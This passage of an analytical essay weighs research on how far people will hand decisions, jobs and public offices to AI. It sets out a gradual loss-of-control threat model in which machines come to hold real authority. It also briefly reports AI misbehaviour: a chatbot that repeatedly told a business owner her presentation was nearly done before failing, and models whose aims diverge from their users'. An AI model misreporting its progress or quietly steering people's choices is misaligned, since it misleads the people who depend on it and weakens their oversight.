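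Public office depends less on customers' tastes, because a country could require every judge and member of parliament to be human even if machines did the job better. Voters might support this because they want representatives who have to live under the laws they pass. Susskind thinks such rules would last only if people believed that a human ought to decide regardless of the results. Someone who wants human judges because they can explain their reasons might change her mind once a machine explained its reasons better. And such a rule would protect only formal authority, since a member of parliament could still vote as her software advised.

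### Jobs and pay so far

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown since then, even though they use AI enthusiastically, and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was almost as good as theirs nearly a decade ago. When he and his colleagues looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers, they found that every one had been under financial pressure. He argues that jobs survive because cheaper work attracts more customers. This protects jobs as long as each extra order takes some human time, but once machines can fill the whole order, new customers no longer create work for people.

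A stable number of jobs can also hide a loss. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023 without machine translation. In Narayanan's own example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose. But American banks now employ far fewer tellers than in 2010, partly because customers started banking on their phones instead of visiting branches.

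Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official data on their earnings and hours. They found that AI chatbots had made no significant difference to either by 2024, and could rule out average effects of more than about 1 per cent. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, but no similar fall among older workers in the same jobs. Both results could be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Neither study covers the far more capable models of 2026.

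The figures on adoption are dated too. *Narayanan's AI as Normal Technology slides* for the World Bank report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. AI companies now use it far more than that in their own research, and other employers may follow.

More recent assessments don't settle how far this will go. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts uneven effects on jobs and recommends targeted policies over sweeping ones. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) says the pace and size of job losses are uncertain but argues for helping workers now. The evidence so far fits gradual change better than sudden mass unemployment, but people who expect a slow loss of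 control also predict gradual change.

The fall in jobs for young workers is a particular problem for Narayanan's picture of people supervising machines. Engineers usually learn to judge code by writing a lot of it, much of it in their first jobs. If firms give beginners' work to AI, they may still have plenty of people who can check it in 2030, but many fewer by 2050, when today's supervisors will have retired.

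## Do people give up decisions when a machine decides better?

Narayanan's crane operators let the machine lift the load but decide where it goes. This arrangement works only if people want to keep deciding, and do so even when the machine would usually decide better. Opponents of a handover tend to assume that people will want to, while those who expect a gradual loss of control doubt that wanting to will be enough. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly in short experiments with a few dollars at stake.

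### What people pay to stay in charge

Someone who won't let a colleague decide for them may enjoy being in charge, or may wrongly believe they are the better judge. Proof that a machine decides better would remove only the second reason. Two experiments from 2014 separated the two reasons.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz paired each "principal" with an "agent". Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and how much effort to buy. More effort raised the chance of success. The principal started with this right and had to name the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand it over. At that effort, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a gamble with a known chance of a known payment. Later in the session, the experimenters offered her the same two gambles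 as lotteries that involved no decision right, and asked how much money each was worth to her.

A principal who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the lottery that matched giving up control about 17 per cent more, so they had required a better gamble before they would give it up. Overconfidence can't explain this, because success depended on how much effort somebody bought, not on skill. A dislike of risk can't explain it either, because the same person valued both lotteries.

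In *The Control Premium*, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let each participant bet either on answering a quiz question correctly herself or on a partner answering one. They separately asked how likely she thought each of them was to be right. An overconfident participant would also overstate her own chances when asked, so comparing her bets with her answers removes the effect of overconfidence. To maximise expected earnings given those beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of her expected earnings to make the decision herself, a sacrifice known as the control premium.

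A premium of that size keeps people deciding for themselves only if they think they are nearly as accurate as the machine. Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time. Someone who would sacrifice 15 per cent of her expected gain to stay in charge will go on deciding if she thinks she is right at least 76.5 per cent of the time, which is 85 per cent of 90. Someone who would sacrifice only 8 per cent has to think she is right about 83 per cent of the time. Below those figures, each of them would rather let the machine decide.

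Nobody knows whether people would pay the same premium to keep control of a decision about marriage or voting as they would for a quiz question. The premium might be much larger, and people might not give up some decisions at any price. Both experiments also offered people a human partner, and they might feel differently about a machine.

### Avoiding machines and preferring them

Algorithm aversion means avoiding a machine's judgment even when it is known to be more accurate than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term in 2015, after experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

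Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People changed their estimates more in response to a piece of advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. The two findings may therefore conflict less than their names suggest, since people can trust an algorithm more than they trust strangers but still trust themselves most.

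People seem much less averse to using an algorithm when they keep a small say in the decision. When Dietvorst and his colleagues let people adjust the model's forecasts, many more agreed to use it, and about as many agreed when they could make only small changes as when they could make large ones. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic choices. They varied how much say people kept and how good the results would be, and found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Both factors mattered, and their relative importance depended on the kind of choice. They also criticise some earlier studies for telling people less about the algorithm's abilities than about the human's, which favoured the human.

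Aversion to algorithms can also be measured in money. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) had people make a series of choices between their own assessment and an algorithm's, and varied how much money they would gain or lose by ceding control. If someone lets the algorithm decide only when that pays two euros extra, her reluctance amounts to about two euros. Information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, even when ceding control cost more than trusting themselves, but they still used it less than they should have. Some of the reluctance therefore came from not knowing how good the algorithm was, and some of the rest may have come from a liking for control.

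### An adviser or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) offered people an AI system that bargained better than they did and let them decide how much to use it. The 243 participants played online in groups of three, trading coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values, so a well-chosen trade could leave both sides better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A Delegate moved on the player's behalf, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline help on any turn.

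When players were asked which AI they would want if they played again, 44 per cent chose the Advisor, 19 per cent the Delegate and 15 per cent the Coach, while 21 per cent wanted no AI. Yet the Delegate seemed to help groups the most. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised that by 8.4 percentage points. The Advisor raised it by 0.6 points and the Coach by 2.6, but either increase could easily be due to chance.

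Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's gain significant in their abstract, but the evidence is weaker than that, and luck probably accounts for part of the gain. If the Delegate made no difference, a gain that large would still turn up about 3 per cent of the time. They tested three kinds of help, which made a chance result more likely, and correcting for this raised the figure to 10 per cent, twice the usual cut-off. Groups with the Delegate also did slightly better than copies of the AI did in simulations without people (about 62 per cent of the possible gain against 59.5), although players used it for only half their offers.

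Zhu and colleagues blame the Advisor's poor results on a "human filter". Players who asked the Advisor for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often making it smaller than larger. After hearing from the Coach, only 30 per cent changed the offer they had drafted. But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because accepted trades that began with AI help were worth almost as much in the Advisor games (3.20 each) as in the Delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed unaided, which were worth 2.68 in the Advisor games and 3.11 in the Delegate games. Perhaps good offers from delegates improved everyone's bargaining. Or perhaps, as Zhu and colleagues concede, skilled players chose to play unaided when the only help available would have made the move for them.

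The players preferred the kind of help that left them in charge, and one praised the Advisor because "I still have full control". That preference may not amount to a control premium, because the instructions deliberately did not mention that the AI bargained better than people, so players could not know what they might lose by keeping control. For the same reason, the experiment shows algorithm aversion only in a loose sense, though Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation. Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the players' choices, since the people who wanted no AI had started out with the least confidence in their own play.

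Players in the Advisor games controlled their own offers but often used the machine's. They asked the Advisor for help with 55 per cent of their offers and sent 71 per cent of its suggestions unchanged, so nearly 40 per cent of all offers in those games came straight from the machine, compared with 49 per cent in the Delegate games. Some players may have studied each suggestion and agreed with it, in which case they did decide. But players had only a minute per turn and spent about ten seconds of it waiting for the AI, so others may have kept little more than formal authority over the offer.

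### What people say they would keep

People usually say they would want an AI to do part of a task, rather than all or none of it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Each person judged one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. In 15 per cent of the 2,601 answers people wanted the AI to do everything, in 16 per cent they wanted it to do nothing, and in the other 69 per cent they wanted something in between.

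| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People were also keen to hand over their communication, giving the AI the entire task in 25 per cent of answers. In written answers, many described dividing the work with the AI. One would let an AI adjust the treatment of a health condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Workers say similar things about the tasks in their own jobs. But Wheeler and colleagues found that people explicitly asked to approve, review or have the last word in only 8.8 per cent of the written answers. Others may have taken this for granted or not thought about it.

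The best predictor of how much people would delegate was how far they trusted the AI with the task. With other factors held constant, the wish to automate was about 1.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, at the top of the five-point trust scale than at the bottom. It was only about 0.3 points lower among people who worried most that life would become less exciting or fulfilling than among those who worried least. If trust is the cause, people could hand over much of what they now want to keep as machines improve, and keep a smaller part because they value doing it. But the survey can't establish the cause, since people may also come to trust whatever they already want to use. Its participants had all used AI before and 62 per cent liked it, so a representative sample would probably want to keep more tasks for themselves.

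Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. That preference depended partly on what people were told. A brief account of the data behind the algorithm cut the majority by 11 percentage points, while a brief account of the human's expertise raised it by only 3.

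### Letting the chatbot decide

Surveys record what people expect to do, whereas chatbot companies can see what they actually ask for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and the team used Claude itself to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for three kinds of risk:

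- **Reality distortion:** the user could come to believe something false, for example because Claude agrees that her colleagues are spying on her.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets Claude rule on what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user leaves decisions that depend on her values to Claude, or has it write the words, as when she sends a break-up message exactly as Claude drafted it.

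Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. People thus seem to defer most where they might be expected to guard their judgment most closely. Wheeler's respondents, who were different people answering about different tasks, said they would keep AI at a distance from their emotional lives.

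In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of approving ratings than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that users had already acted or judged against their own values. Some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted and they had sent. But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, because people don't object to a false belief while they still hold it.

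These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues could not see what most users did next or what their values were, and they stress that deferring to somebody is not in itself disempowering. A man who cannot find the words for a letter to his estranged father, for example, may have good reason to be grateful for a draft. Most users who got verdicts and scripts had asked for them. They may still have surrendered more than they noticed over many requests, but conversation logs can't show this because they don't connect one person's requests over the months.

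### Cognitive surrender

Logs also can't show whether people would have decided better alone. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

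In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. The experimenters had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short, confident explanation.

| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 45.8% |
| With AI, when its answer was right | 71.0% |
| With AI, when its answer was wrong | 31.5% |

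People opened the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 per cent of the time and wrong ones 80 per cent. People with AI were also more confident (77 per cent, against 65 for those without it), though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem.

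The name is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. On puzzles where the machine was wrong, people consulted it 53 per cent of the time and followed it in 80 per cent of those cases, so they submitted its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles. But their accuracy on those puzzles was only about 14 points lower than that of people working alone. They would probably have got roughly two-thirds of those answers wrong anyway, since the machine was recommending the mistake people tend to make. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then read the same answer from ChatGPT did not surrender much. The remaining third is still a serious loss. Following ChatGPT was also reasonable for anyone who knew it usually solved such puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

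Money and feedback made people more likely to reject the machine's wrong answers, but they still did worse with a faulty assistant than with none. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right, which showed them the machine's mistakes. They rejected its wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the others. Their accuracy on those puzzles was 45.5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on a puzzle they had to solve without AI.

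Feedback may matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38 per cent. People trusted the assistants a lot at first and lost that trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

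People will probably be worst at judging machines on the most important decisions, because they can rarely check whether those decisions were right. A passenger can tell whether a driverless car has crashed, but someone who lets a chatbot choose between two careers never sees how the other would have gone. A minister who follows a model's advice on schools may wait fifteen years for the results, and people may then disagree about what caused them.

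AI advice can also remove the doubt that would lead someone to check it. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When people were not paid for accuracy, their average confidence was 76 with the advice and 30 without it. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that they could still tell when they did not know but had stopped bothering to.

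### Refusing in principle and yielding in practice

The same people can insist on human decisions in a survey and accept a machine's answer four times out of five. This is partly because survey respondents can reject machines for a whole kind of decision without any effort, but when a chatbot offers help with a single decision, refusing means doing the work themselves. Schaap and Bosse cite a finding by Mark Himmelstein and David Budescu that people's stated preference for human advice did not predict which advice they used.

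The control premium is also what people pay for the right to decide, and they can value that right without using it. Zhu's players could have the Advisor, and the veto that came with it, for free. A manager who signs rosters she hasn't read still holds the right that Bartling's principals were reluctant to sell, and she might fight hard to keep it if someone proposed removing the need for her signature. A society could therefore be full of people who would never agree to give up the right to decide but still approve almost everything that machines propose.

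Each lapse is also easy to justify. Suppose one monthly roster in 50 contains a serious mistake, and checking a roster takes two hours. Skipping one check carries a 2 per cent risk, which a tired manager might sensibly accept. If she skips every check, the chance of missing at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent, over a year and about 52 per cent over three years, though she never decided to accept a risk that high. Because most months pass without trouble, her experience seems to confirm that she was right not to check.

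Many people feel they are gaining control. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. The most common experience was feeling more able to shape their own lives. One American business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her leave a religious cult and fulfil more of her potential.

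Many of these users also worried about becoming dependent or losing their mental sharpness, and most were very sceptical about what AI would do to society, but they did not plan to use it less. A German actor and writer said of its social effects, "I can't stop it." Beacock and colleagues note that feeling more capable is different from being more capable. Their sample consisted of people who had stuck with chatbots, so it is weak evidence about those who tried one and gave it up. Still, it shows why a warning about surrendering agency may not persuade the people it is meant for, who think of the chatbot as something that helped them get a better job or fix the door.

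### A test in real workplaces

The experiments on control lasted about an hour, and the Claude study could not track people across conversations. A better test would follow people for at least a year in work that matters to them, using a machine whose accuracy the researchers know. For example, researchers could study hospital ward managers who use software to draft staff rosters. Before the software arrives, each manager would state which decisions she would never leave to it and how often she intends to check its drafts. The researchers would then randomly assign managers to use the software either as an adviser, whose drafts they must approve, or as a delegate, which sends out rosters unless they step in. Half of each group would receive a monthly report of the software's mistakes.

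The researchers would also plant an occasional flawed draft, much as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies, and stop it before it reached a ward. If managers stay in charge as they intend, they should find about as many planted flaws in the twelfth month as in the first. If they yield by habit, they should find fewer while still stating the same principles. Roughly 95 managers in each group being compared would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of flaws found, even if each manager saw only one flawed draft at each stage.

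At the end, the hospital would offer to buy each manager's right to overrule the software, at a range of prices. Some managers would refuse any reasonable sum and would also have caught most of the flaws, as we would expect of people who value making decisions. Others might also refuse after spending a year approving drafts without reading them. The size of this second group would show how often people still want control after they have stopped using it.

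## Would workers, managers and voters let machines take jobs and offices?

A ward manager who stops checking rosters gives up some of her own decisions, but the hospital's board decides whether she keeps her job. Parliaments and voters decide whether a machine may hold public office. Since other people usually decide who holds a job or office, the wishes of the current holders matter only if employers, customers or voters take notice.

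### What workers want machines to take

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. The workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before rating a task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their jobs to automation. The average rating was above 3 on 46.1 per cent of the tasks. It reached 4 on only 7 per cent and was 2 or less on only 6 per cent.

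In 69 per cent of the favourable answers, workers said that automation would free their time for more valuable work. That assumes they would keep their jobs and that their employers would have better work for them. A credit analyst who no longer reads routine financial statements might get more interesting cases, or the bank might decide that it needs half as many analysts. Workers in arts, design and media were much less willing, and favoured automating only 17 per cent of their tasks. One wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but not to create content.

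When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI from day to day, 28 per cent expressed some fear or dislike. Of these, 45 per cent (about 13 per cent of all the workers) doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 23 per cent (about 6 per cent of all the workers) feared for their jobs. Better AI would deal with the doubts about reliability but increase the fear of job losses, so workers' resistance could grow or shrink as AI improves.

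The survey is less informative about how much say workers want to keep. Shao and colleagues used a five-level "Human Agency Scale", which runs from AI doing a task alone to AI needing continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for more human agency, but they had asked how much collaboration a task would need, which depends partly on what AI can do. An engineer who believed that AI could design a bridge alone might still want to design it herself, and one who hated filing expenses might think the software would need her help. The answers will change as the machines improve if they were mostly predictions, but if workers were mostly saying what they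 wanted, there will be conflict in jobs such as programming and proofreading, which the experts already thought AI could mostly do alone.

### The dull tasks and the good ones

Workers would like AI to take the drudgery and leave the rest, as people who are optimistic about AI at work often expect. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks against five statements, such as that the task felt pointless or that they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to give it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less help with such tasks. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' details and vital signs much less so.

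A task that feels pointless to the person doing it can still matter to someone else, as those records do to the next nurse on duty. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a reliable machine could keep such records while people did the work they valued. But they measured only which tasks workers would like AI to take over, and developers and employers may choose differently.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classed tasks as likely to be exposed to AI if they fell in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents. They found that exposed tasks gave workers more creativity, happiness and freedom than other tasks did. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationship building. If this is right, AI may reach some of the work people like best before it relieves them of the work they like least.

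The evidence is fairly weak, though. People rated only 171 tasks, and Ranjit and colleagues used a language model to imitate human ratings for 10,131 tasks. When they repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone, six of their seven main results held up, but the one about creativity did not. They also counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Exposure also includes tasks that AI only speeds up. For example, an art director whose software produces the first layout might lose the part of the job she loved, or she might have more layouts to choose from.

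Investors do not seem to follow workers' wishes closely either. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. The number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the work people wanted to give up and the work they wanted to keep.

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) describes how developers might profit when automation makes meaningful work feel pointless. Suppose a translator accepts 20 pounds an hour because she finds her work meaningful, but would want 25 if it felt pointless. If a translation machine takes the meaning away, her employer has to pay her 25 to stay, so the machine's developer can charge almost 25 instead of almost 20. This is a theoretical model, and it works only if wages rise to make up for the lost meaning. A translator who fears being replaced may not be able to ask for a rise.

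Some workers avoid AI because they worry about how using it makes them look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if an evaluator thought well of them. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their work suffered. This reluctance could disappear quickly if employers began to reward people for using AI, so it does little to protect anyone's job.

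### Which occupations the public would give up

People seem more willing to automate other people's jobs, provided the machines are good. For *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating ten. Given what AI could do at the time, majorities supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations. That rose to 58 per cent when people were asked to imagine that AI did the job's core tasks better than humans and at a much lower cost.

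They also used seven statements to measure moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) quote one of the statements in *Morally Repugnant AI?*: "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." About 12 per cent of occupations counted as morally barred, meaning that their average score was clearly above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

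| Occupation | Moral repugnance at using AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| People who look after children | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

People were reluctant to automate the remaining 30 per cent or so of occupations, but did not bar it on moral grounds. Better technology was not enough to win majority support for automating the jobs of bakers and nuclear reactor operators, for example.

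The survey counted every occupation once, although the United States has far more childcare workers than switchboard operators, so 58 per cent of occupations may be a very different share of jobs. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so one person's answer could decide whether it had majority support. Chance could easily have misclassified a particular occupation, but it cannot explain the overall rise from 30 to 58 per cent.

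A more serious limitation is that the respondents had little at stake. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) notes that nobody asked them about automating their own occupations. Riley himself suspects that people may be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening". A cashier who agrees that machines could do accountancy might vote differently after losing her own job to one.

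Moral objections could weaken for the opposite reason, if refusing a machine became expensive. But some evidence suggests that people act on them. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises research by de Mello and colleagues, who found that people with stronger moral objections used AI less. A one standard deviation increase in objections predicted a 42 per cent drop in use, even where AI would have benefited the person, and the objections preceded the drop by up to 573 days. This doesn't prove that the objections caused it. The research also concerns people's own use of AI, which they can usually avoid, but they don't have the same control over whether their bank uses AI to assess their mortgage.

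Moral boundaries can also change. In the early nineteenth century many Americans considered life insurance a sacrilegious bet on death, but by the end of the century it was a respectable way to provide for a family. People might likewise come to accept machine therapists, particularly if they had grown up with them. Or they might come to object more strongly, as they have to child labour.

AI can also take over an occupation one task at a time, even if the public would refuse to hand over the whole job. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which uses of AI they considered acceptable, and found that people accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution." A priest might use AI for the parish accounts, then for research, and eventually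 for a first draft of the sermon. His congregation would probably never agree to replace him with a machine, but they might not object to any of those steps, even if they heard about them.

Public opinion would also protect people unequally. Friis and Riley found that the jobs in which people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ women and White workers. People already accept more use of AI in the jobs of cashiers and conveyor operators than the technology is capable of, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Those workers could expect little public sympathy if they went on strike against automation.

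### How a director can keep the title and lose the decisions

Where the public insists on a human judge or director, that person may still have only formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how this happens between a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent). Both look into possible projects, some of them so bad that neither would pick one blindly. If the boss has studied the matter, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate has, she approves his proposal because it is probably better than doing nothing. He therefore has real authority over whatever she has not studied, though she keeps formal authority over everything.

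Suppose the agent is a machine that advises a company director. She gets a value of 1 from each matter she checks, since she then finds the best option for herself. On the rest, the machine finds a good option with probability *e*. Its choices are worth only 0.9 to her, because its aims differ a little from hers. If she checks a share *E* of all matters, the effort costs her *E*²/2, so each extra check costs more than the one before. Her expected gain per matter is

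*E* + (1 − *E*) × 0.9*e* − *E*²/2.

Checking one more matter gives her 1 instead of 0.9*e*, a gain of 1 − 0.9*e*, but the effort of checking it takes away *E*. She should stop when the two are equal, at *E* = 1 − 0.9*e*. The machine in effect decides the unchecked matters for which it finds an option, a share of (1 − *E*)*e*.

| Chance that the machine finds a good option | Share of matters the director checks | Share the machine in effect decides | Director's expected gain |
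|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

As the machine improves, the director goes from checking more than half of all matters to checking about a ninth, and the machine ends up deciding 88 per cent of what happens in her name. Yet she has no reason to complain, because she is better off at every stage and keeps her title and her right to overrule the machine.

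The director could resist by continuing to check 55 per cent of matters after the machine had become nearly perfect, leaving it to decide the other 45 per cent. Her expected gain would then be 0.80 instead of 0.90, a loss of about 11 per cent. That is within the range that people sacrificed in the quiz experiment on the control premium, so a director who valued control as much as they did might go on checking. But they gave up their own money, while much of the director's sacrifice would come from her shareholders, who could replace her with someone less attached to making decisions. Competitors could also take advantage of her company's higher costs.

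Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overload and urgency. Both are likely with AI, which can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them. If each check took the director twice as much effort, she would check half as many matters. With the best machine, she would check only 5 per cent, and the machine would decide 94 per cent.

In the model, a director should also keep checking if the machine's choices carry a risk of rare disasters. A value of 0.9 is an average, and it could include such disasters. Suppose the machine's choices are worth 0.95 to her in 99 cases out of 100, but the hundredth loses her 50. The average is then 0.44, and she should check 56 per cent of matters even if the machine nearly always finds something to propose. But a real director wouldn't know about the hundredth case until it happened. Aghion and Tirole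 largely exclude such losses by assuming that the agent's preferred project leaves the boss no worse off than doing nothing.

A director may also not know how far the machine's aims differ from her own. In tests that made AI models rank the interests of different groups, Park found that the seller's training could reverse a model's ranking. If the director bought such a system, she would be guessing at the 0.9 that her decision to trust it depended on.

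Aghion and Tirole found another reason to delegate to a human subordinate. A subordinate who is often overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so his boss may gain by promising not to interfere. Software doesn't get discouraged, but the employees who work with it might. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) therefore studied whether an organisation should give the final decision to an employee or to an AI system. If the AI decides, the employee has little reason to learn about the choices and may "fall asleep at the wheel", as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) puts it. An organisation that needs the employee's knowledge may do better to let him decide, even if the AI's aims are closer to its own. It may also prefer a less reliable AI, because people pay more attention when they can't count on the machine.

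This gives firms a selfish reason to keep people in charge, which is probably more reliable than goodwill. But the reason lasts only while an attentive employee improves on what the machine would do alone.

### A minister and some directors made of software

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and oversee public procurement. He promised that government tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Diella appeared on the screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and told members that it was constitutional, even if it was not human.

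Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the president's decrees covered 16 ministries as well as the virtual one. But according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Diella was not on the list of cabinet members, and the president made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella was making real decisions, and an information technology specialist told DW that it was "just a chatbot". Diella was still answering simple questions on the government website where it had begun as an assistant.

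Unlike the machine in the director's company, which decided most matters without any title, Diella had a title but no legal power and, as far as anyone could tell, no influence over contracts. Rama had the legal responsibility, and critics feared he would also gain power. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that he had made the appointment without public debate and that no independent watchdog could examine the system. It warned that patronage could continue behind a façade of transparency. That fear is reasonable even if the software works perfectly, because if Diella did choose contractors, the officials who wrote its criteria could favour a friend's company and then truthfully say that no human had picked the winner.

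At least one person already holds a government responsible for its AI minister. AFP's *Actor behind Albania's AI 'Minister' wants her face back* (2026) reported in February that the actor whose face the government uses for Diella, the AI minister, had begun a legal fight to stop it. She accused the government of exploitation.

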